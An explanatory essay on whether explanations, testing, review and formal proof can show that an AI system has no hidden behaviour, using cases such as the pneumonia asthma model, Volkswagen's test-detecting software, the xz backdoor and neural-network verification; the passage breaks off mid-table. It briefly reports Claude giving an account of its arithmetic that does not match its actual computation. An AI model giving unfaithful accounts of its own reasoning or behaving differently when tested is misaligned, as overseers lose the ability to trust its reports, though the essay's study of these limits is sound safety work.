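# Can AI explanations show that a system does the right thing for the right reasons?

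## What an explanation would have to show

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why it produced a particular output. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) lists several uses for explanations, including showing that a product complies with the law, deciding whether to act on a prediction, and contesting a decision after the fact. A more ambitious use is as evidence of safety. Someone reads the explanation, finds the reasons good, and concludes that the system works properly and does nothing unexpected in the background. A medical case is the easiest way to see how much an explanation would have to show to justify that conclusion.

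*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple formula with one weight for each fact about the patient. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A less accurate model learned readable if-then rules, including the strange rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

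The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Testing the model on held-back patients could not expose the problem. The asthmatics among them had received the same care, so rating them as low risk was usually correct. If doctors had used the model to choose whom to send home, asthmatics could have missed the treatment that kept their risk low.

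The team rejected the neural network because they could not tell what else it had learned besides the asthma pattern. They knew several ways to fix that pattern, such as retraining the network without asthmatics, but there could have been others they didn't know about. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the network rated pregnancy as protective. The team used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern but could be corrected by changing one weight. About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients. They found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. The original study had missed both. Nobody could read any of these patterns off the neural network itself, so we can only infer from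 the shared data that it had learned them.

Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that tapped out the answers to sums by watching its questioner's posture. The horse nearly always failed when it could not see the questioner. The effect is common, and the review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists image classifiers that rely on background textures, medical imaging models that rely on hospital identifiers, and language models that pick up on patterns in the prompt.

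### Three claims

Someone who trusted the pneumonia network might have been trusting any of these:

- The output claim: the outputs are correct on the cases that someone has checked.
- The process claim: those outputs come from the intended process.
- The absence claim: the system contains no behaviour beyond what is intended, on any input it may meet.

The output claim, that the system gives the right answers, is the easiest to support. It takes a set of cases with known answers and a count of how many the system gets right. There was good evidence of this kind for the pneumonia network.

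Correct outputs, however many, do not establish that a system reached them by the right process. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every possible input. One network came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which networks evolve by open-ended search. The other was conventionally trained to reproduce the skull. Internally, the evolved network comes close to a modular design in which each part handles one regularity of the image, while the conventionally trained one splits the same regularities into redundant pieces that interfere with one another. These are toy networks, but they show that correct outputs do not, in general, imply a particular process.

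The process behind a system's outputs matters because it affects how the system handles inputs nobody has checked. A pneumonia model, for example, is more likely to work at a hospital with different admission habits if it tracks how ill patients are rather than how doctors treated them. The process might matter little for a fixed system if someone had checked every input and found every output right. But nobody can check every input to a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^47 possible prompts of just ten fragments.

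Larger networks show the same gap between output and process. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs of one small language model that differed only in their random starting point. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that isn't repeated. All ten runs were 91 to 99% accurate. The researchers looked for the smallest set of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that carries the answer. To test a set, they copied its heads' outputs from a prompt with a different right answer, and counted the set as sufficient if the model switched to that answer more than 90% of the time. One head was enough in two runs, two heads in four runs, and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, the smallest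 set the search found had five heads.

He and colleagues also measured how much evidence different claims about a mechanism require, and their result helps explain why the absence claim is so much harder to support. Showing that some set of at most two heads is enough only requires finding one such set and testing it, while showing that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every alternative. In seven language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, certifying claims of the first kind took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, each a change to the network's internal state followed by a check of the output. Ruling out every pair of heads took 100,000 to 300,000. Even that was a relatively easy negative claim, because it concerned one task and a finite list of alternatives. The absence claim covers every behaviour on every input, and nobody has a list of those to check.

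An explanation of one output can therefore support at most the process claim, and only for that input. McDermid and colleagues call such an explanation local, and one that describes the whole model global. The difference matters for neural networks because the features that drive the output can change from one input to the next. An explanation of why the pneumonia network rated a particular 80-year-old as high risk could be accurate and contain nothing about asthma. But one accurate explanation of one asthmatic's low score would have been enough to show that the network was unsafe for deciding admissions.

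### What there is to explain

If people could read a trained network as a programmer reads source code, they would have much less need of explanations. A neural network is a long calculation. The input becomes a list of numbers, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new one. In the simplest kind of network a layer computes

h′ = f(Wh + b)

where h is the incoming list, W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and f is a simple fixed function applied to each number. Language models add attention, which mixes in lists from other positions in the text. The list at one layer and one position is an activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the numbers in the middle, between the words that go into the company's language model, Claude, and the words that come out. Once training ends the weights stay put, while the activations are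 different for every input.

Training automatically adjusts a neural network's weights, a little at a time, until the network does well at its task. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), developers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge.

To make asthma lower a risk score, a programmer would have to write a line of code that does so, and a reviewer could find it. A reviewer could also find the asthma weight in the logistic regression model. In a typical neural network, hardly any weight has a meaning of its own. The asthma entry feeds into many neurons (a neuron is one number in a layer's list), each of those feeds into many more, and the effect on the final score depends on everything else in the patient's record. According to OpenAI, each neuron in an ordinary language model connects to thousands of others,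 and most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions.

How easily people can trace a network's computation depends partly on how they train it. OpenAI trained small language models with the vast majority of weights forced to zero, and researchers traced how one of them closes a string of Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. The few connections they identified could still do this after the rest of the model was removed, and the model failed when those connections were removed. But these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and large parts of their computation remain uninterpreted.

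### Kinds of explanation

Since people can't read the weights, they rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the output. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that contributed most to a classifier's answer. On some horse pictures, the heat map for one accurate classifier was brightest over a source tag in the corner.

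A self-explanation is a language model's explanation of its own answer. In an example from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude was asked how it had added 36 and 59, and it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

A learned explanation comes from a model trained to explain another model or its internal states. For example, Anthropic's natural language autoencoders turn activations into English text. They produced descriptions of Claude planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit" before it had written the line.

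These explanations differ in how closely they are tied to the actual computation. The heat-map method uses the network's own numbers to divide the output score among the pixels, so that the shares R₁, R₂ and so on add up to the score f(x). This is a real but weak constraint, because many different divisions have the same total. Nothing comparable constrains a self-explanation. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude does addition, they found parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out its last digit, but Claude's own explanation did not describe this method. A learned explanation is tied to the activation only through its training objective, and Anthropic warns that its autoencoders sometimes invent details that were not in the text.

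### Faithfulness and plausibility

Claude's account of its arithmetic is clear and convincing, and it describes a correct way to add, but Claude didn't get the answer that way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it.

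People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Testing whether people make better decisions with the explanation does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights showed how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats usefulness as a third property, separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

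So faithfulness needs its own tests, and those tests rest on assumptions. One assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found in the literature is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If that were true, a method that gave different explanations for two models with the same predictions would have to be unfaithful. The skull networks are a counterexample. They give the same output for every input but work differently inside, so a faithful method should explain them differently, and would fail the test as a result. Another assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because one bad case is enough to disprove it, while a proof might require checking every possible input.

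They also doubt that any explanation will be faithful everywhere. An explanation loses information by simplifying, so on some inputs it will differ from what the model does. They recommend asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs. That is sensible for many purposes, but it does little to support the absence claim, because an unexpected behaviour could be in the part that the explanation leaves out. Something like this happened to Lapuschkin and colleagues, who inspected heat maps by hand for all 20 kinds of object in their image collection and missed that a neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the artificial padding at the edges of the pictures. They noticed this only when they grouped the heat maps by computer.

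### Specification and assurance

Even a faithful explanation only describes how a system made its prediction. McDermid and colleagues observe that explanation methods can show which features carried weight in a prediction but cannot give good reasons why those features should carry weight. Someone has to supply the standard for judging whether the system relied on the right features.

In conventional engineering, that standard is a specification, which states precisely what a system must and must not do so that people can check the system against it. Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence and argument, that the system meets its specification in its conditions of use. McDermid and colleagues describe how developers of critical software define the key requirements first, refine them at each stage, and verify the finished system against them. Developers of machine learning systems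 instead train a model on examples, measure its performance, and repeat until it performs well enough. In *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2024) point out that there is often no formal specification, only incomplete data and people's subjective feedback. They propose that the system explain its behaviour and that a critic signal whether the explanation passes. But the critic must already have some idea of which explanations should pass, and that idea is a specification even if nobody has written it down.

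"The right reasons" is a specification in the same sense. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) remarked that the asthma pattern is neither right nor wrong in itself. An insurer that wants to forecast deaths and set aside money would benefit from using it, since asthmatics with pneumonia die less often under existing care. But a hospital must not use it to decide whom to admit. The model and the faithful explanation of its output are the same in both cases, and only the requirement differs.

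For the hospital, a first attempt at writing the requirement down might be

risk(x, asthma) ≥ risk(x, no asthma) for every patient record x

so that adding asthma to a record never lowers the score. This is precise enough to test, or even to prove, and a proof would cover this requirement and nothing else. It is also too weak. A network that ignored the asthma entry altogether would satisfy it, and might still give asthmatics low scores by way of wheezing, which is another of the 46 facts in each record. Caruana warns that deleting the troublesome variables from the data does not solve the problem.

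Establishing the absence claim takes much more than one good requirement, because a behaviour is unexpected only relative to some account of what people expect. The team in the 1990s could have written a rule for asthma and might have guessed at one for pregnancy. It had no particular reason to write one for chest pain until a readable model revealed the pattern two decades later, and even then Caruana and colleagues wanted further investigation before changing the model.

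## How ordinary software earns trust through testing, review and use

Unexpected behaviour is an old problem in software, and engineers have mostly dealt with it by testing. Testing a program doesn't require understanding how it works, so the same statistics apply to a flight controller and a neural network.

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use, and testers draw n inputs at random from that same mix. The chance that all n tests pass is

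(1 − p)ⁿ

A clean run is less likely the larger p is, and the largest p that would still give one 5% of the time is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 tests without a failure justify 95% confidence that the program fails on fewer than one input in 1,000. On their own, they can't justify a stronger claim at that level of confidence, even if the program is perfect.

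For software that runs continuously, engineers count hours without failure instead of tests passed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the most frequently quoted requirement for airliners as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take about three billion hours, or 342,000 years, without a failure.

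### Attempts to get round the arithmetic

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined the obvious shortcuts, including testing many copies at once. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one failure per billion hours. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but they thought projects could rarely afford more than ten copies.

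Another shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after its programmers had removed one bug, and on 0.08% after they had removed six. A flight system that takes ten inputs a second must fail on no more than about 3 inputs in 10^15. If the program kept improving at the same pace, it would reach that rate once 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

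Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to become confident that it hadn't except to run the software for a long time again.

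Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But versions don't fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly. A feasible amount of testing also can't establish independence at such low failure rates. If two versions shared a fault that appeared once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

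The remaining option is to bring in confidence from elsewhere, such as the developers' track record. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. For that observer,

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so the program has an even chance of lasting as long again. An observer who wants to end up with even odds of a million failure-free hours, after only a thousand hours of testing, must essentially have believed in those odds at the start. Track records are usually too short to support such a belief. If a development method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, similar reasoning puts its chance of success on the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 6/7 after five successes.

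Testing can support more modest claims. British nuclear guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini describe them, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and about 30,000 tests without a failure are enough to support that figure. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and deny ever having set a fixed limit. They note that faster computers make it possible to simulate far more testing, but people then have to trust the simulator and the method for judging which answers are correct.

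### When use differs from the tests

All of these figures hold only if the test inputs resemble the inputs the program will receive in use. According to Littlewood and Strigini, nobody in 1993 knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Physical structures are easier to predict, since a bridge that holds 100 tonnes will normally hold 50. Software failures come from particular combinations of events, so a program can work on two inputs and fail on one between them.

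The standard example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance units used software that had worked on Ariane 4. In June 1996 the new rocket gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 had, and a number became too large for the space the programmers had given it. The backup unit was running the same software and had already failed for the same reason. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Ariane 4's successful flights were evidence that the software worked only on Ariane 4's trajectory.

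Attacks are a more extreme case of the same problem. If a flaw affects one request in a trillion, ordinary users might never run into it, but an attacker who knows about it can trigger it every time. A failure rate therefore means little unless we know who is choosing the inputs.

### What review adds

Since testing cannot establish the low failure rates required in aviation, regulators also rely on how people build and check the software. Littlewood and Strigini quote an early edition of the industry's software standard, which concluded that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors well enough, and so set no numerical limit. They took this to mean that certifiers would require a very low failure rate and then accept some other, insufficient kind of evidence for it. The paper *design for validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation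 Authority, who admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

The current edition, DO-178C, dates from 2011. It grades software by the harm a failure could cause, from Level E (no effect on safety) to Level A (catastrophic). At the higher levels, reviewers check each stage of the work against the one before, from the first requirements to the finished code. At Level A, someone other than the author must review the code.

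The standard also requires traceability, a record linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The links must work in both directions. Following them forwards shows whether the programmers forgot a requirement, and following them backwards shows whether any code has no requirement behind it. The backward check is directly relevant to the absence claim, because code that nobody asked for is one place where there could be unexpected behaviour.

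Coverage rules help with the same search. Engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests run. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. The exception is code meant to stay switched off, and developers must show that it does. At Level C the tests must run every statement, and at Level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

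For example, a program might allow reverse thrust if

(wheels on ground AND throttle idle) OR maintenance mode

These three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough to show that each condition matters. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, and the minimum is 11 tests.

Tests with full coverage can still miss errors. A single test with x = 3 covers a line that divides by x − 7, but the line fails when x is 7. Traceability also can't reveal that a requirement was wrong. The flight-control software that contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, broadly did what its designers had specified, but the specification let it push the nose down based on a single sensor. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that, even after decades of use, there was little hard evidence of how much such recommended practices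 improve the finished software.

All of these checks assume that a reviewer can tell what each line of code is for, and that an untested line indicates untested behaviour. Neither assumption holds for a trained network. If every layer computes f(Wh + b), then every input goes through the same multiplications, so engineers could reach full statement coverage by testing a single picture. They could also trace the lines that do the multiplication to a requirement, but they couldn't do the same for the individual weights, which determine the network's behaviour.

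### Hidden behaviour in readable code

Readable code does not rule out hidden behaviour either. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into the form that a computer runs. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, argued that a compromised compiler could add unwanted behaviour to the programs it builds, including new versions of the compiler itself. Even a careful reading of all the source code would not reveal this behaviour.

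People can partly guard against this by building the same source with a second, unrelated compiler and using the result to check the first, or by having several parties build a program separately and compare the copies. These checks work because the source code determines what the program should do, so a mismatch is evidence of tampering or error.

Volkswagen deliberately hid software in its diesel cars that detected when a car was probably undergoing an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. More laboratory tests would not have revealed this, because the 3/n bound covers only the conditions that the tests sample, and the software behaved differently outside them.

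The discovery came from measuring cars in use. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two of the three, both Volkswagens, far exceeded emissions limits. Regulators in California and at the US Environmental Protection Agency investigated and refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 models, and the company admitted what it had done in September 2015. Outside researchers did not publish an analysis of the mechanism in the engine software until *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017), by which time they knew what to look for.

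In 2024, malicious code got into xz, a free compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system, even though nearly everything in the tool was open to review. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to xz for more than two years, earned the trust of its overworked maintainer, and become a maintainer too. Releases in February and March contained a hidden way into computers that used xz alongside a common remote-login program. The malicious code was not in the source files that reviewers normally read, and the released package differed from the public repository.

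Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the xz backdoor by accident. While measuring a database's performance, he noticed that logins on his test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should and using too much processor time. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the bad versions had reached most stable releases of Linux. As with Volkswagen, the first clue was strange behaviour, not a suspicious line of code. Freund could then follow that clue to the exact files responsible.

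### The flaws that AI found in 2026

Most unexpected behaviour in software is accidental, and in 2026 people found many flaws they had previously missed. Security researchers record publicly known flaws in a catalogue called CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for the year by 13 November. Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people using AI to search for flaws. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

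The totals don't show how old each flaw was, and some were surely in new code. AI tools also produce false alarms and more reports than maintainers can handle. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), Anthropic had 37,966 candidate flaws on its list on 2 November, and outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009.

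Maintainers have not always agreed with those favorable reviews. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck also credits Anthropic with only 442 of the year's CVE entries, about 0.5%, and counts 217 findings marked as fixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) instead reports 629 confirmed patches, compared with 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects.

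PHP is a clearer case of old code with an old flaw. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the programming language runs some 70% of websites. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that were more than a decade old. Under the right conditions, either could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. If a request used up its allotted memory at the wrong moment, the more prominent flaw could cause PHP to leave half-finished internal data behind and later treat it as valid.

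According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of the memory flaw while fixing a problem found by a 2024 audit, PHP's first external security audit in years. Nobody could find a practical way to exploit the flaw. The security team drafted several repairs, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs, and the work stalled repeatedly over many months. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a way to exploit the flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

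InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes came out. Whittaker judges that the world largely avoided mass attacks, partly because the flaws were hard to exploit and partly because the biggest web hosts had received the patches early.

Before all this, PHP had about as much evidence from use as any software could have. Its source code was public, its developers had reviewed it for years, and outside auditors had just examined it. This was good evidence that PHP handled ordinary requests correctly, but weak evidence for the absence claim that no request could take over a server. Events in 2026 suggest that a lot of widely used software has been in the same position. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the people behind PHP's core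 security as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. When people say that an AI system should meet the standard of ordinary software, this is often the standard they are setting. Formal verification can do better for some programs, although people have found bugs in verified code too.

### What trained networks lack

Even so, PHP's developers had an advantage over the developers of a neural network because they could locate the flaws. Both were in memory management and error handling, parts of PHP with names, known purposes and people who understood them. When a program misbehaves, its engineers can usually narrow the search to a part whose purpose they know and compare what it does with what it should do. A neural network's developers have no such parts to start from, because nobody assigns functions to its neurons.

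Conventional software also has a readable history. After Freund's warning, people could go through the changes that Jia Tan had made to xz, see when each one was added, and return to an earlier version. Developers of neural networks can return to copies saved during training, but two copies differ by a very large number of small adjustments to the weights, with no record of what any of them was for.

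Repairs to software are often local, but not always. PHP's memory flaw was hard to fix because nearly every request passes through that part of the program. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers had to patch seven more critical flaws in November, one of which came from an incomplete fix in October. Still, a reviewer can read the lines that a patch changes and look for other code that depends on them. If the parts are well separated, this review gives some reason to think that earlier tests of the rest still count. Retraining a network to remove one behaviour, however, usually shifts weights throughout it. Without some other argument that the rest of its behaviour has stayed the same, the earlier tests no longer count, and the n in 3/n goes back to zero.

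## Mathematical proof for programs and for neural networks

Testing a program supports claims about inputs similar to those that someone has tried. A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, including the ones an attacker would choose. Take a program that receives two whole numbers and returns the larger:

if a ≥ b, return a; otherwise, return b

Its specification might be

result ≥ a, result ≥ b, and (result = a or result = b)

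The proof has two cases. If a ≥ b, the program returns a, which meets every part of the specification. If a < b, it returns b, which does too. With 32-bit numbers, there are 2^64 possible pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

Someone writing the specification could easily forget the part in brackets. Without it, a program that always returned the largest number the computer can store would also meet the specification, and a proof that it did would be valid.

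In formal verification, people write the specification and the proof in a precise language, and a program called a proof checker checks every step. No method can decide for every program whether it meets its specification, so someone has to find each proof, but a computer can easily check a proof once it is finished.

### What the proof of a real program covers

The best-known verified program is probably seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs can do with memory and devices. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, give its size as about 10,000 lines of code, with 200,000 lines of proof. The main theorem has the form

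behaviours of the code ⊆ behaviours that the specification allows

To prove it, the developers showed that the code and the specification start in matching states. They then showed that every step the code can take from a matching state corresponds to something the specification allows, and leads to another matching state. The code therefore never departs from the specification, however long it runs.

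The seL4 project describes the result as proof that the code behaves as specified "and nothing more". This is the absence claim for a real piece of software, relative to a written specification. Aviation engineers look for the same thing through traceability, but by inspection rather than proof. Further proofs show that the specification stops one program from reading or changing another's data without permission. On some processors the proofs also cover the machine code, so people no longer have to trust the compiler, the weak point Ken Thompson described in his lecture. According to seL4's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the proofs for 32-bit Arm chips are the most complete, while those for x86 chips stop at the C code.

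People still have to trust everything outside the proof. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the hardware. Devices that write directly to memory could overwrite the kernel unless someone also verifies their drivers. The proof that secrets do not leak ignores timing, so a program might still learn secrets from how long the kernel takes to respond.

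The developers finished the main proof in 2009. According to the seL4 project itself, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel.

Researchers outside its development team have tested CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code does. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. CompCert's errors were in the parts without a proof. They found no wrong code from the verified part after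 about six years of processor time.

### How verified software fails

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy examined three verified systems that coordinate data across several computers. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They also looked for bugs in the verified protocols and found none.

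A dispute in 2026 shows that software described as "verified" can still contain serious flaws. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen, which the paper calls CE Labs. Nine were in unverified code. One of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another could make a counter wrap round to zero, so that the software encrypted two messages with the same number, which it must never use twice.

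Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied a week after Kobeissi's first findings with *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), which argues that proofs eliminate whole classes of bugs from the code they cover and let reviewers concentrate on the rest. The main example is HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source and 1,800 lines of supporting C. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, and users more commonly found errors in the supporting code. Bhargavan added that proofs so far covered only part of the newer library, libcrux, and that nobody had found a bug in that part.

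Kobeissi's company then looked for one. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reports three errors in libcrux's specifications and proofs, and the later version of Kobeissi's paper counts four. One concerns a step that expands a d-bit number y back to its original range. The official standard requires

(3329 × y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down

but the specification had 1664 in place of 2^(d−1). That is the correct constant for the reverse operation, which appears just above it in the file. With d = 4, the number 0 should expand to 0, and under the specification it expands to 104.

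The code itself used the right constant, so a proof that the code met this specification should have failed. The proof was never run because the project's settings made the checker accept that part without checking it. Another proof relied on the statement that numbers from 0 to 4095 all fit in a single bit. The checker skipped this proof by default because it belonged to a slow module, but the documentation listed the module as fully verified.

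Neither error made the running code wrong, so the episode partly supports Bhargavan's view that most bugs users encounter are outside the proofs. But the errors also mean that some of the proofs Cryspen advertised did not exist.

Fonseca and colleagues and Kobeissi together describe 29 bugs. Twenty were in the unproved parts of the system around the proved code, six were wrong specifications, and three were in proofs or in the tools for checking them. The researchers looked for bugs where they expected to find them, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, engineers know what to do about each kind. They can test the unproved parts, have someone else review the specification, and run the checker on everything.

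### Bounding a network's output

A trained network is also a program, and people can prove things about it. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, and two neurons that use the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x + 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose y must never exceed 2.5. h₁ lies between 0 and 2 because x + 1 does, and h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Within these ranges, y would be largest if h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, and smallest if h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1. So y lies between −1 and 2, which proves the requirement for all of the infinitely many inputs. This method is called interval bound propagation.

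The true range is narrower. If x is negative, h₂ is zero and y = x + 1. Otherwise y = (x + 1) − x = 1. So y is between 0 and 1, but interval bounds can't even prove that it stays below 1.5. They allow for h₁ = 2 together with h₂ = 0. This can't happen, because h₁ is 2 only when x is 1, and h₂ is 0 only when x is zero or less.

The problem gets worse with depth. If we feed y into another copy of the same two neurons, and then another, the ranges are:

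| Copies | Proved range | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −2 to 3 | exactly 1 |
| 3 | −3 to 4 | exactly 1 |

Each copy starts from a range that includes impossible values and then adds impossible combinations of its own.

Better tools track how each neuron depends on the input and split the problem where a ReLU switches regime. Splitting our example at x = 0 gives the exact range of 0 to 1, because the two x terms cancel on one side and h₂ is zero on the other. But every neuron that could be in either regime may need its own split, so n such neurons can require up to 2^n cases, or about 10^90 for 300 neurons.

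Nobody knows a method that always avoids this growth. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that checking such properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, for which people have sought them for decades without success. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Each input stands for a statement that is true (1) or false (0), and the network can produce a certain output exactly when some combination of values solves the puzzle. A fast way to rule out that output for any such network would therefore be a fast way to recognise unsolvable puzzles. This result concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier to check.

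### What the tools can prove in 2026

Developers of these tools compete every year on a shared set of problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 of these and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Some of its results were:

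| Task | Parameters | Inputs covered | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | Ranges of five measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety of simple controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Every state within set bounds | 6 | 6 | 0 |
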